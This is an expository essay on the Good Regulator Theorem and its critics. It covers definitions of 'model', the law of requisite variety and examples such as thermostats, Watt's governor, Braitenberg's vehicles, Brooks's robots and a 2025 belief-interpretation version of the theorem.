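Richard Kennaway, a critic who argues from control engineering, took up these questions in comments on both of Harwood's posts. Harwood had used a thermostat as the standard example of the theorem's setup, one that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature (S) and turns on heating or cooling in response. Kennaway objected that an ordinary room thermostat measures the temperature of the room (Z). It switches the heat on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, and has no information about the weather or how much heat it is supplying. A heater twice as powerful would let it cope with colder days but would not otherwise change its performance. Kennaway finds no model in it, and he argues that the theorem doesn't cover the thermostat or any other controller that senses the variable it controls.

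Harwood answered that his diagram represents one step in time, and that several copies joined in sequence could represent feedback. Kennaway rejected this because time is continuous and because, in his view, an endless chain of identical steps amounts to a loop. Another commenter accepted the chain but corrected its arrows so that each outcome influences the next action and the state of the system does not influence the action directly.

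The corrected arrows are a bigger problem for the theorem than continuous time. Dividing time into steps loses little, because readings taken every few seconds would capture almost everything about a room's temperature. But the arrows make it hard to decide what S should stand for. If S is the weather, the thermostat cannot sense it. If S also includes the room's present temperature, the thermostat can sense that part, but its earlier switching helped produce it, and the proof requires probabilities that the regulator cannot influence.

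Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* suggests another approach. It treats everything that happens to a water-bath in a year as one "Grand Disturbance", and all the bath's reactions as one "Grand Response". If we treat the thermostat the same way, S is a whole year's weather, which the thermostat cannot influence. But a policy P(R | S) could then set January's heating according to the following December's weather. A real controller has only the information that has reached it so far, so the theorem still does not apply.

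In a comment on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Kennaway asked for a practical example of a system the theorem describes and listed what he thought was missing from the setup. Harwood conceded that the setup is a toy model and that he could not think of an example that would meet every objection.

Harwood replied to the objection about the missing target by saying that reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal. If a thermostat leaves a room equally likely to be at any temperature from −25°C to 75°C, the average is 25°C, but a better thermostat keeps the room close to 25°C. Kennaway answered that a worse one keeps it just as close to 40°C. Kennaway is right about the word "good", though this doesn't affect the proof. Harwood half agreed, suggesting that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name.

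Kennaway also objected that the regulator is "working in the dark" because it never sees Z. This objection fails under the theorem's assumptions, because the regulator sees S, and S and its own action together determine Z, so it would learn nothing new by seeing Z. Feedback helps when the regulator sees only part of S, or when nobody knows ψ well enough to choose the right policy in advance. Harwood set the second case aside because the theorem is about the best behaviour, not how a regulator might learn it.

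Two more of Kennaway's objections have partial answers. He noted that real systems are subject to influences nobody has modelled, and Harwood's version for partial information allows for these. He also noted that in a system governed by differential equations, the values of S and R at a given moment do not determine Z. Ashby had dealt with a similar problem by counting the system's initial state as part of the disturbance. That makes the outcome a function of S and R again, but the 1970 proof then applies only if the regulator can see the initial state too.

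The theorem fits open-loop controllers better, which act without measuring the result. Commenters under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* mention dishwashers, and robots that estimate their position from the turning of their wheels. One asked whether a heating system with a good enough model could work from outdoor readings alone. Kennaway replied that the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of adjoining rooms, and the heat given off by people and pets, and that its builders would also need an indoor thermometer to calibrate it. A heating system that measures the room's temperature avoids most of this work. Kennaway's reply was an argument against open-loop control, but it also suggests why modelling seems unavoidable to someone who thinks mainly of cause-controlled regulators.

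The household thermostat is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it does not see S. It is also not optimal, since it lets the temperature drift between its two switching points. But the paper's title refers to every good regulator, and a thermostat is a good regulator by the ordinary standard of keeping a room comfortable. The title is therefore true only if "model" is defined broadly enough to include whatever a thermostat contains.

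## When a regulator's actions count as a model of the system

Conant and Ashby spent more of their paper looking for a definition of "model" than proving the theorem. Their easy case was a replica of Chartres cathedral, which multiplies all three coordinates of every point by the same number, about 1/100. A relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights uses a different number for the vertical. Some models also move, such as electric current in a set of conducting sheets, which can reproduce the flow of groundwater under Arizona as it happens. A model sailing boat moves too, but its behavior is not proportional to that of the full-sized boat, so the relation between the two is complicated.

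Conant and Ashby also tried to define a model algebraically. They began with a strict definition of isomorphism between two relations, in which a one-to-one translation turns one relation exactly into the other. They then loosened it by letting the two sides use different translations, letting the translations merge elements, and replacing "equals" with "is contained in". The result was their own formula for good regulation, which requires every outcome to fall in the set G. If that counted as modelling, every good regulator would be a model by definition and there would be nothing to prove.

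Isomorphism between machines also has several definitions. One uses separate mappings for states, inputs and outputs, and a looser one maps each pair of state and input together. A third ignores internal states and compares only the outputs of two "black boxes" for corresponding inputs. Under a fourth, two boxes are isomorphic if the second undoes the first, as a decoder recovers a coded message. Conant and Ashby admitted that someone could apparently assert almost anything, including the claim in their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions".

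They replied that one case was enough of a whole to be worth stating. R is a model of S if there is a mapping h such that

R = h(S).

More fully, if a disturbance i puts the system into state σ(i) and leads the regulator to action ρ(i), then ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i. Conant and Ashby did not argue that this is what people ordinarily mean by a model, and it is exactly the property their proof establishes, so they did not really resolve the worry they had raised.

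Under this definition, a regulator that follows any mapping from states to actions is a model, however badly it regulates. The definition excludes only regulators that act at random and regulators that respond differently to the same state. If each disturbance produces a different state, the second exclusion disappears, because any rule from disturbances to actions is then also a rule from states to actions. Even when the regulator and the system receive the same disturbance, which Conant and Ashby thought made the modelling "stronger", h can still give several states, or all of them, the same action.

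### A regulator that copies and one that never changes

A small example shows how much the definition lets in. Let the states and the actions be the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and let

Z = S + R modulo 3,

which means adding the two numbers and subtracting 3 if the total is 3 or more. The three states are equally likely. All four regulators in the table satisfy R = h(S).

| Regulator | Actions in states 0, 1, 2 | Outcomes | Entropy of Z |
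|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the state | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Always does the same thing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.58 bits |
| Uses only two actions | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.92 bits |
| Cancels the state | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |

The copying regulator resembles the system as closely as possible, but it does no better than the regulator that never changes, because even a perfect model helps only if something uses it to choose the right action.

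The constant regulator is the opposite extreme. It regulates badly here, but Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* describes a case in which it is optimal. A golfer has to putt a ball into a hole. The state S is the hole's location, and the action R is the angle at which the golfer holds the putter, from 60 to 120 degrees. The ground always slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle. If the golfer always holds the putter at 63 degrees, the outcome is certain, so the regulator is optimal. It is also a model by the 1970 definition, because a constant is a function of S. As Thobani points out, the angle does not model the hole's location in any interesting sense, and probably does not model anything.

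The stricter definition for machines doesn't exclude such cases either, because a homomorphism can also merge all the states into one. For example, a clock with only one hour on its face is a homomorphic image of the 24-hour clock, since advancing the 24-hour clock and then translating its reading gives the same result as translating first and then advancing the one-hour clock. To rule out the putter, the definition would have to require h to keep some or all of the states distinct.

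*Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a note on what the theorem means for reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding it), raises a different objection to the definition. In that field, h is called a policy, and a "model" is a rule that predicts the next state for every combination of state and action, including actions the agent would never take. The mapping h gives only the action to take. Researchers distinguish model-based methods, which learn or use such predictions, from model-free methods, which learn how to act without them. By Conant and Ashby's definition, a model-free method that ends with a deterministic policy has produced a model. The theorem therefore cannot help anyone choose between the two, although people often cite it in favour of model-based methods.

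Wentworth similarly concluded that the paper's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from some information about them. A commenter quotes this verdict under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

### Why the proof does not give an isomorphism

The paper's summary describes the best and simplest regulators as "isomorphic with the system being regulated". The comments after the proof refer to "a homo- or isomorphism", and the theorem itself states only that there is a mapping. The proof supports the theorem's version. It assigns one action to each state but doesn't require different states to have different actions, so the mapping h may merge some states, or all of them, as in the putter's case.

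When the system changes over time, even "homomorphism" can be too strong a term. Suppose the state cycles from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, and the regulator takes action *a* in states 0 and 1 and action *b* in state 2. Its actions then repeat the sequence *a*, *a*, *b*. Sometimes *a* follows *a* and sometimes *b* does, so the current action does not determine the next one. On the 12-hour clock, 4 always follows 3, even though the clock merges morning and afternoon. The regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, but they do not form a smaller working version of the system.

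This cannot happen if h is one-to-one. Each action then corresponds to a single state, and that state has a single successor, so the actions follow one another in the same pattern as the states. In some systems, h has to be one-to-one.

### When the mapping has to be one-to-one

Assume that under any fixed action, different states give different outcomes. (The same assumption ruled out perfect regulation by a regulator that senses only the outcome.) Now suppose a regulator holds the outcome at a single value z, and that it takes the same action r in two states s and s′. Then

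ψ(r, s) = z = ψ(r, s′).

By the assumption, s and s′ must be the same state. No action can serve two states, so h is one-to-one.

The example with Z = S + R modulo 3 meets the assumption, because adding the same number to different states gives different totals. To hold Z at 0, the regulator must respond to states 0, 1 and 2 with actions 0, 2 and 1. To hold it at 1, it must respond with 1, 0 and 2, and to hold it at 2, with 2, 1 and 0. In each case R = z − S modulo 3, so whenever the state goes up by one, the action goes down by one. The regulator uses all three actions, so states and actions correspond one to one, and the summary's word "isomorphic" is justified in this example.

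A one-to-one mapping from states to actions can still regulate poorly. Of the six such mappings from three states to three actions, three hold the outcome constant, while the other three, including the copy, leave all 1.58 bits of entropy in the outcome.

The derivation also does not need Conant and Ashby's requirement of simplicity. A regulator that holds the outcome constant cannot use the same action in two states, even if it sometimes acts at random, so anyone who sees its action can work out the state. The result therefore covers every perfect regulator in such a system, matching the "every" in the paper's title. The caretaker who picks at random between keys that fit is not a counterexample, because the assumption is that the same action never gives the same outcome in two states. His doors do not meet it, since key A opens both door 1 and door 3.

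Now take away one of the three actions, leaving 0 and 1. Two of the three states must share an action, and they then give different outcomes, so the outcome cannot be constant. The best the regulator can do is to obtain one outcome in two states out of three, with an entropy of

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.92 bits.

There are eight mappings from three states to two actions. The two constant mappings leave 1.58 bits of entropy, and the other six leave 0.92. The optimal regulators in this system are therefore all the deterministic ones that use both actions, so optimality is a weak standard for counting as a model.

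How often real systems meet the assumption depends partly on how finely we describe the outcome. With the heating fixed, a simple house settles one degree colder for each degree the outdoor temperature drops. A heating system that keeps the house at exactly 20°C must therefore give a different amount of heat for each outdoor temperature, so we can work out the outdoor temperature from its output. But if anything from 19 to 21°C will do, one setting can serve a two-degree range of outdoor temperatures. Ten settings are then enough for everything from −10 to 10°C, and knowing the setting only tells us which two-degree range the outdoor temperature is in.

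### The law of requisite variety

The two-action example is an instance of the law of requisite variety, Ashby's best-known principle. He set it out in his 1956 textbook and again two years later in a paper since reprinted as *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991). "Variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. If a system has n states and its regulator has m actions, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below n/m. Taking logarithms to base 2 and writing V for variety measured in this way,

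V(Z) ≥ V(S) − V(R).

Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety." It holds on the condition already used, that different states give different outcomes under any fixed action. If a regulator has m actions for n states, it must use at least one action for n/m or more states, and each of those states gives a different outcome. With three states and two actions, n/m is 1.5, so there must be at least two outcomes.

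Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), give the same argument in words: a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will let two different values through. They also explain what happens when the condition fails. Systems often absorb disturbances without any help from a regulator, which they call buffering, and they subtract a term K for it:

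V(Z) ≥ V(S) − V(R) − K.

People often quote the law in the stronger form that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this as a general rule, citing a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. It has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with an environment that contains many kinds of danger and opportunity. Thobani's sloping ground is an extreme case of buffering, in which the slope does all the regulating and the golfer needs no variety.

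They also say on their page, more loosely, that a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to "represent" it. This goes further than the law, which limits what a given number of actions can achieve but does not determine which action goes with which state. The copying regulator can therefore have all the variety it needs and still fail.

A version in terms of entropy takes account of how the actions are used. Under the same condition, once the action is known, the state and the outcome determine each other, so they are equally uncertain. Knowing the action cannot make the outcome less certain on average. It follows that

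H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S; R),

where I(S; R) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. With a fixed action the entropy of the outcome would be H(S). A regulator can therefore lower it by no more than the information its actions carry about the system. In the table, the regulator with two actions reveals 0.92 bits and lowers the entropy by 0.67. The copy reveals 1.58 bits and lowers it by nothing.

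This is a respectable version of the idea behind the title. It applies to both perfect and imperfect regulators, including those that act at random. In systems that meet the condition, it also requires a positive amount of information whenever a regulator does better than it could with any single fixed action.

### Keys and locks

John Baez, who did much to shape how people understand the paper, wrote about it on his blog in 2016. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls his post quite good, but more an attempt to work out what the paper means than an explanation of it. Ruffini cites the post for the criticisms that the paper defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish the headline claim. Both criticisms seem fair. The definition R = h(S) is precise enough, but readers have to pick it out from half a dozen rivals, and it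 is far weaker than the word "isomorphic" suggests.

Daniel Scholten was more sympathetic. His 44-page primer works through the proof slowly. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which relies on the primer instead of the original, concludes that if two states need different actions to reach the same outcome, an optimal regulator must treat them differently, and calls this almost trivial. The conclusion holds when perfect regulation is possible, but it can fail otherwise. In the modulo 3 example with three states and two actions, every pair of states needs different actions to reach a shared outcome, yet every optimal mapping must assign the same action to two of the states.

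Scholten also wrote a more philosophical paper called *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens*. The comparison is a good one, and it happens to fit the case in which the stronger word is justified. An ordinary cylinder lock contains a row of pins of different lengths. The key has to lift each pin so that its top is level with the edge of the cylinder. Where a pin is long the key must be low, and where it is short the key must be high, so that

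height of key + length of pin = a constant.

A lock and its key work like the modulo 3 example. A key of a given height brings only one length of pin to the right level, so anyone holding the key can work out the lengths of the pins. All the wrong keys give the same result, a door that stays shut, but the argument still holds because the derivation needs only that no action produce the *desired* outcome in two different states.

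The comparison is also misleading because a key is cut for one lock and does not respond to anything. A regulator is more like a locksmith who looks at each lock and picks a key for it, and h corresponds to the locksmith's rule for choosing. If every lock needs its own key, the rule is one-to-one. If the building has a master key, the locksmith can use it everywhere without looking, just as the golfer can leave the putter at 63 degrees. The master key may still match something all the locks share, but an observer cannot tell from the locksmith's choice of key which lock is in the door.

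### Shared information in place of a mapping

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) abandons the mapping and defines a model by shared information. Ruffini treats the regulator R and the world W, meaning everything outside the regulator, as two computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and K(W, R) for the length of the shortest description of both programs together. The information they share is

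M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits saved by describing them together. The regulator contains a model of the world if M(W:R) is greater than zero. Put differently, someone who already has the regulator's program can describe the world more briefly. The theory fixes these quantities only up to a small error, which grows with the logarithm of their size, so very small amounts of shared information do not count.

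Ruffini measures success by the gap Δ = K(y) − K(x), where x stands for the readings from the world with the regulator on and y for the readings with it off. The main result is an inequality for the probability that a particular pair of programs produced x:

P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language.

The derivation starts by giving each program, before any readings come in, a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. After the readings, a pair (W, R) that produces x has a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). Ruffini then replaces K(W, R) with K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). Because the world can produce y without the regulator, K(W) cannot be much smaller than K(y). The exponent is therefore at most about M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), and dropping the K(R) term gives the inequality.

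Ruffini assumes that both programs are deterministic, that no noise enters from outside, and that preferring short programs is a reasonable way to weigh explanations, but not that anything is linear or that regulation is perfect. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Ruffini suggests compressing both sets of readings with the same file compressor and comparing the compressed lengths.

The inequality does not support Ruffini's conclusion that M(W:R) is very unlikely to fall far below Δ, with a probability of at most about 2^(−k) for a gap of k bits. A counterexample is a radio that plays a million bits of random noise unless someone holds down the mute button, with a regulator that always holds it down. Muting replaces a million bits of noise with silence, so Δ is about a million. The regulator's program is a few bits long and cannot share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is close to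 zero. According to the inequality, any one such radio with its regulator has a probability of at most about 2^(−1,000,000). But there are about 2^1,000,000 such radios, one for each sequence of noise, and their combined probability does not shrink as the noise gets longer.

The K(R) that Ruffini drops also matters. Restoring it makes the exponent −Δ minus the difference K(R) − M(W:R), which is the part of the regulator's program unrelated to the world. Irrelevant material in the regulator therefore lowers the exponent. A very short regulator has little material of any kind, so sharing no information with the world barely lowers its exponent.

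The radio example is like the putter example. Under the fixed action "mute", every sequence of noise gives the same outcome, which the condition for Ashby's law forbids. Without some such condition, a constant regulator can regulate well, so a model isn't necessary for good regulation under any definition of "model" that excludes constant regulators.

Shared information is closer than R = h(S) to what people mean by a model, though. It comes in degrees, and a constant regulator shares almost no information with the system. The measure also covers the program that produces the regulator's behaviour, which might contain facts about how the world works as well as responses to its present state. A tide predictor would share a lot of information with the tides, since knowing its design makes them easier to describe.

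But the definition is symmetrical, so if a regulator contains a model of the world, the world contains a model of the regulator to the same degree. Shared information can also have a common origin. If a boiler and its controller come from the same manufacturer and run the same long timing routine, M(W:R) is large even if the controller never uses the routine to anticipate what the boiler will do. Thobani requires a model to make predictions that an agent can use, and neither a mapping nor shared information guarantees that.

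## Regulators that seem to have no model

People who doubt that regulation requires a model usually point to machines that seem to work without one. The best known are the governor of a steam engine, the imaginary vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, and the robots that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The steam governor

A steam engine that drives machinery has to keep its flywheel turning at a steady speed while the workload and boiler pressure vary. James Watt solved this with a device that millers already used in windmills. A vertical spindle turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the flywheel slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

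The philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this governor with an imaginary computational one. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, lists the steps the computational governor would take. It measures the speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed, calculates how far to turn the valve, turns it, and starts again. Its parts exchange symbols for speeds and pressures. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps or symbols, and van Gelder concluded that it contains no representations. He thought that cognition might work similarly.

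The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed. Let ω be the speed of the engine, nω the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms and θ their angle from the vertical. Then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − c dθ/dt,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c measures friction at the hinges. The first term throws the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third damps their swing. At a constant speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel:

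cos θ = g / (l(nω)²).

Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees if the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees if it turns 60 times. Anyone who sees the settled arms can work out the speed.

Van Gelder replied that this match holds only at equilibrium. When the load or the pressure changes, which is when the governor matters most, the arms take time to catch up. The angle of the arms also sets the valve, so it is both a cause and an effect of the engine's speed. He preferred to describe the governor and the engine as coupled systems, in which the state of each determines how the other changes.

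Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), defends the objection. For him, a representation is something that stands in for something else in a process that uses it. The governor works because the angle of its arms stands in for the flywheel's speed, and the valve responds to the arms and not directly to the flywheel. A representation does not have to be reliable. An alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks if it only ever gave false alarms. By this standard, the arms can lag slightly behind the flywheel and still represent its speed.

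Bechtel's argument is the stronger one, but his conclusion is modest. The arms stand in for the present speed, much as the float in a water tank stands in for the water level. The governor doesn't use them to predict a later speed, so they are not a model in Craik's sense.

Conant and Ashby's theorem does not cover the governor because, like a household thermostat, it senses only the outcome, but their definition of a model can still apply. Suppose the boiler pressure is constant and the engine has settled under some load. A heavier load leaves the engine running slightly slower, with the arms lower and the valve wider open. The valve opening is therefore a one-to-one function of the load, R = h(S), and by the 1970 definition the governor is a model of the load, even though it never senses the load directly. While the arms are still moving, the opening also depends on where they were a moment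 earlier, so the definition no longer applies.

Wheeler rejects the suggestion that the governor is equivalent to a look-up table, because a device that consults a table measures, then looks up the answer, then acts, whereas the governor does everything at once. Conant and Ashby's h is a table of this kind, but a regulator does not have to consult it, only to act in agreement with it. Van Gelder could accept this without giving up his view of what is inside the governor.

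### Braitenberg's vehicles

Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes simple carts whose sensors connect directly to their motors. One cart has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side. If a lamp is on the left, the left wheel turns faster and the cart veers right, away from the lamp. If the wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed.

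In another design the wires are uncrossed, but light slows the motors. The wheel nearer the lamp slows more, so the cart turns to face the lamp and comes to rest in front of it. Braitenberg also imagined motors that speed up as the light grows stronger, up to a point, and then slow down. A cart with these motors may approach a lamp, turn away when the light becomes too strong, and circle back.

Braitenberg expected people who watched the carts to call the first a coward and the second aggressive. He described the one that stops in front of the lamp as loving. But he also pointed out that the carts contain only the few sensors, wires and motors their builder put there.

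Suppose the third cart's job is to park near the lamp. Its motor speeds depend only on its two sensor readings, which depend only on the lamp's brightness and position relative to the cart. The motor speeds are therefore a function of the system's state, so under the 1970 definition the cart is a model of its surroundings, with the wiring as h. This h maps many different states to the same motor speeds, because two readings cannot determine brightness, distance and direction all at once.

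The theorem does not apply to any of these carts. Its proof requires states whose probabilities the regulator cannot influence, but a cart changes its position relative to the lamp whenever it moves.

### Brooks's robots

Similar designs became a research programme in artificial intelligence. Most researchers wanted a program to build a symbolic description of the world, reason about it and then act. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that a robot properly connected to the physical world soon stops needing such descriptions, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

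Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override signals in a lower one. The lowest layer of Allen, his first robot, treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, added up the pushes and moved the robot accordingly. The next layer made Allen wander by picking a random heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects without hitting them, and their whole program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

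Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The modules that produced its behavior sent no signals to each other. One module lined the robot up with a can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to move the arm once the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Because the robot did not rely on expectations about what would happen next, it would grasp a can that a person handed to it and pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

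Herbert's grasp reflex fits R = h(S), where h assigns the same action to a can on a desk and a can in someone's outstretched hand. Allen's wandering does not fit, because its headings are random. If Allen's only job is to avoid collisions, then it is a good regulator but not a model, even by the 1970 definition, like the caretaker who uses any key that fits. The theorem does not actually apply to these robots, because they change the states to which they respond. Their timers and stored values can also make their actions depend on earlier events.

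Brooks's argument is strongest when a robot can sense everything it needs at the moment it needs it, and weaker when the robot has to reach somewhere out of sight. His robot Toto could do this, and it had a map. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, part of its control network became the marker for that place and formed links to the markers of neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from the destination's marker along the links and guided the robot there. The map had no central store, but it held information about parts of the building that Toto could not currently sense. Brooks presented it as evidence that his approach could handle maps. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with one of Brooks's earlier papers, quotes his later remark that critics often took that paper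 to advocate "absolutely no representation".

### A theorem about coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues presented their version of the Good Regulator Theorem in October 2025 at a conference on artificial life, a field that has produced many agents with no obvious model. They accept these examples but argue that an observer can still interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

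They treat the agent and its environment as two machines joined in a loop. Time passes in discrete steps and nothing happens at random. If the agent is in state x and the environment in state y, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action a = α(x), which depends only on its own state.
2. The environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading o. Both depend on y and a.
3. The agent moves to a new state x′ = u(x, o).

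The two machines form a single system whose joint state is the pair (x, y). Every pair has exactly one successor, (x′, y′).

The observer chooses a *good set*, G, of pairs that count as success. For a thermostat, G might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. For an animal that regulates its own temperature, G would restrict the animal's state instead of the environment's.

It isn't enough for the system to be in G now. A car that is speeding towards a wall has not crashed yet, but it may be too late to stop. Virgo and colleagues therefore look for a *regulating set*, Q, with three properties:

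- Q contains at least one pair.
- Every pair in Q is also in G.
- The successor of every pair in Q is also in Q.

A system that starts in Q never leaves it, so it never leaves G either. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

Given a regulating set, the observer can attribute a belief to each of the agent's states:

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in Q}.

When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that Q pairs with x. These beliefs don't assign probabilities to the states. If B(x) contains one state, the agent is certain of the environment's state, and if it contains every state, the agent knows nothing about the environment.

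To count as beliefs, these sets also have to change sensibly over time. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is in one of the states in B(x), takes the action α(x) and receives the reading o. She can work out what would have happened from each of those states and discard any that would have produced a different reading. The remaining possibilities for the new state form a set that we can write as update(B(x), α(x), o). The belief map is consistent if, for every x and o,

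update(B(x), α(x), o) ⊆ B(u(x, o)).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The new belief must include everything that is still possible, but it can also include extra possibilities, because a person may forget details she no longer needs.

### Why regulation and consistent belief are equivalent

The main step in the proof shows that B is consistent exactly when Q is closed, meaning that no pair in Q has a successor outside Q.

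Suppose that Q is closed. Take any agent state x and any environment state y in B(x). By definition, (x, y) is in Q, so its successor (x′, y′) is also in Q, and y′ is in B(x′). The new belief therefore includes every possibility consistent with the reading. Conversely, suppose that the new belief always includes all these possibilities. Then whenever (x, y) is in Q, y′ is in B(x′), so (x′, y′) is in Q, and Q is closed.

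The other two properties of Q can also be stated in terms of B(x). Q contains at least one pair exactly when some B(x) is not empty. Q lies inside G exactly when, for every agent state x, the goal is met in all the environment states in B(x). An observer can therefore interpret a good regulator as always believing that its goal is met and updating its beliefs consistently. Conversely, an agent is a good regulator if it can be interpreted this way, with beliefs about its actual environment.

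The theorem requires neither minimal entropy nor simplicity. Unlike a related theorem about controllers by the same group, it also applies when the agent observes only part of its environment. It can therefore cover the steam governor, if we describe the governor in short time steps and let x be the angle and movement of its arms. The belief for each x can be a range of speeds and loads, so the theorem can still apply even though the arms lag behind the engine.

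Unpredictable loads are not necessarily a problem either, since y can include hidden facts that determine future loads. But Virgo and colleagues do not see an obvious way to extend the theorem to probabilities, so it applies only to regulators that never fail once they are in Q. If a robot drops one can in a thousand, the theorem applies only if G allows those failures or Q excludes them.

### A shutter and a doorstop

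Suppose that a shutter should be open by day and shut by night. Day and night alternate at each step, and a timer flips the shutter at each step too. The good set contains two pairs, (open, day) and (shut, night). Each is the successor of the other, so the good set is closed and Q can be the whole of G. The belief map is then

B(open) = {day}, B(shut) = {night}.

An observer can therefore interpret the shutter as believing "day" when it is open and "night" when it is shut. If it is open, the next state of the environment is night, and the shutter shuts and now "believes" that it is night.

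The interpretation depends on the goal. Suppose someone wants the shutter open at night to let in cool air and shut by day to keep out the heat. The good set is now (open, night) and (shut, day), which is also closed. When the shutter is open, we now interpret it as "believing" that it is night, although the shutter and its timer are unchanged.

The theorem also does not take into account how the shutter keeps time. For the original goal, the timer can be compared with a light sensor that opens the shutter when the reading is "day" and shuts it when the reading is "night".

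| Present pair | Next pair with the timer | Next pair with the light sensor |
|---|---|---|
| open, day | shut, night | shut, night |
| shut, night | open, day | open, day |
| open, night | shut, day | open, day |
| shut, day | open, night | shut, night |

Both shutters are good regulators with the same Q and the same belief map. But if a power cut throws off the timer, its shutter stays wrong forever, while the light sensor corrects its shutter at the next step. The definition does not distinguish them because it requires only that *some* starting point leads to lasting success.

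Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an example of a trivial model. It has one state, takes one action and receives one possible reading, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it. This belief is that the environment is in Q, the set of states from which the door will stay open. Q might be very complicated if it has to describe every gust of wind and every push that the door can withstand. But the belief never changes, because if the environment is in Q now, it will also be in Q at the next step. Under the theorem, the doorstop counts as having a model, though Virgo and colleagues do not think we need to take this seriously.

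### What the observer contributes

The theorem covers every good regulator partly because it requires so little of the regulator. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Their definitions hardly distinguish the agent from the environment, so an observer could also treat day and night as an agent with beliefs about the shutter.

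These choices are not arbitrary, because only a closed set gives consistent beliefs. An observer who adds the pair (open, night) to Q for the timer-driven shutter, but leaves out its successor, is mistaken about how the shutter behaves. The patterns are real, but they belong to the agent and environment together. Taking the shutter apart would reveal a timer, but nothing in the timer indicates whether "open" should mean day or night.

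Conant and Ashby hoped to convince designers that they must begin with a model, but Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw this conclusion from their own theorem. A carpenter can make a good doorstop without describing how the door moves. An observer who attributes a belief to the doorstop has to know which states the door can withstand, but neither the carpenter nor the doorstop needs to know this.

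### Measuring whether a model is trivial

Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses, looks for clues and rules out suspects. Her beliefs must change with what she finds for her to solve the case. They call her highly *intertwined* with her environment and place most systems of interest somewhere between her and the doorstop. They do not define a measure of how intertwined a system is, although they suggest that numerical measures might help to compare interpretations.

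One simple candidate is the information that the agent's state carries about the environment's state when all the pairs in Q are equally likely. The doorstop scores zero, and the shutter scores one bit because we can tell from its position whether it is day or night.

But the score depends on the choice of Q. Suppose someone straps a watch to the doorstop, and the watch shows whether it is day or night. If the observer includes in Q only the pairs in which the watch is right, Q is still closed, and the doorstop has one bit of information about the time of day, even though this information does not help hold the door open. Using the largest possible regulating set solves the problem. The door stays open whether or not the watch is right, so the largest set includes both cases, and the score falls to zero. The shutter keeps its one bit because its goal requires its position to match the time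 of day.

Even with this correction, the timer and the light sensor get the same score. A measure that separates them would have to consider what happens when something goes wrong. The timer achieves lasting success from two of the four possible starting pairs, and the light sensor does so from all four. Another test is to fix the sensor's reading at "day". The shutter would then stay open all night, which shows that the regulator's success depends on what it senses. The timer has no sensor, so it would fail this test for being intertwined with its environment.

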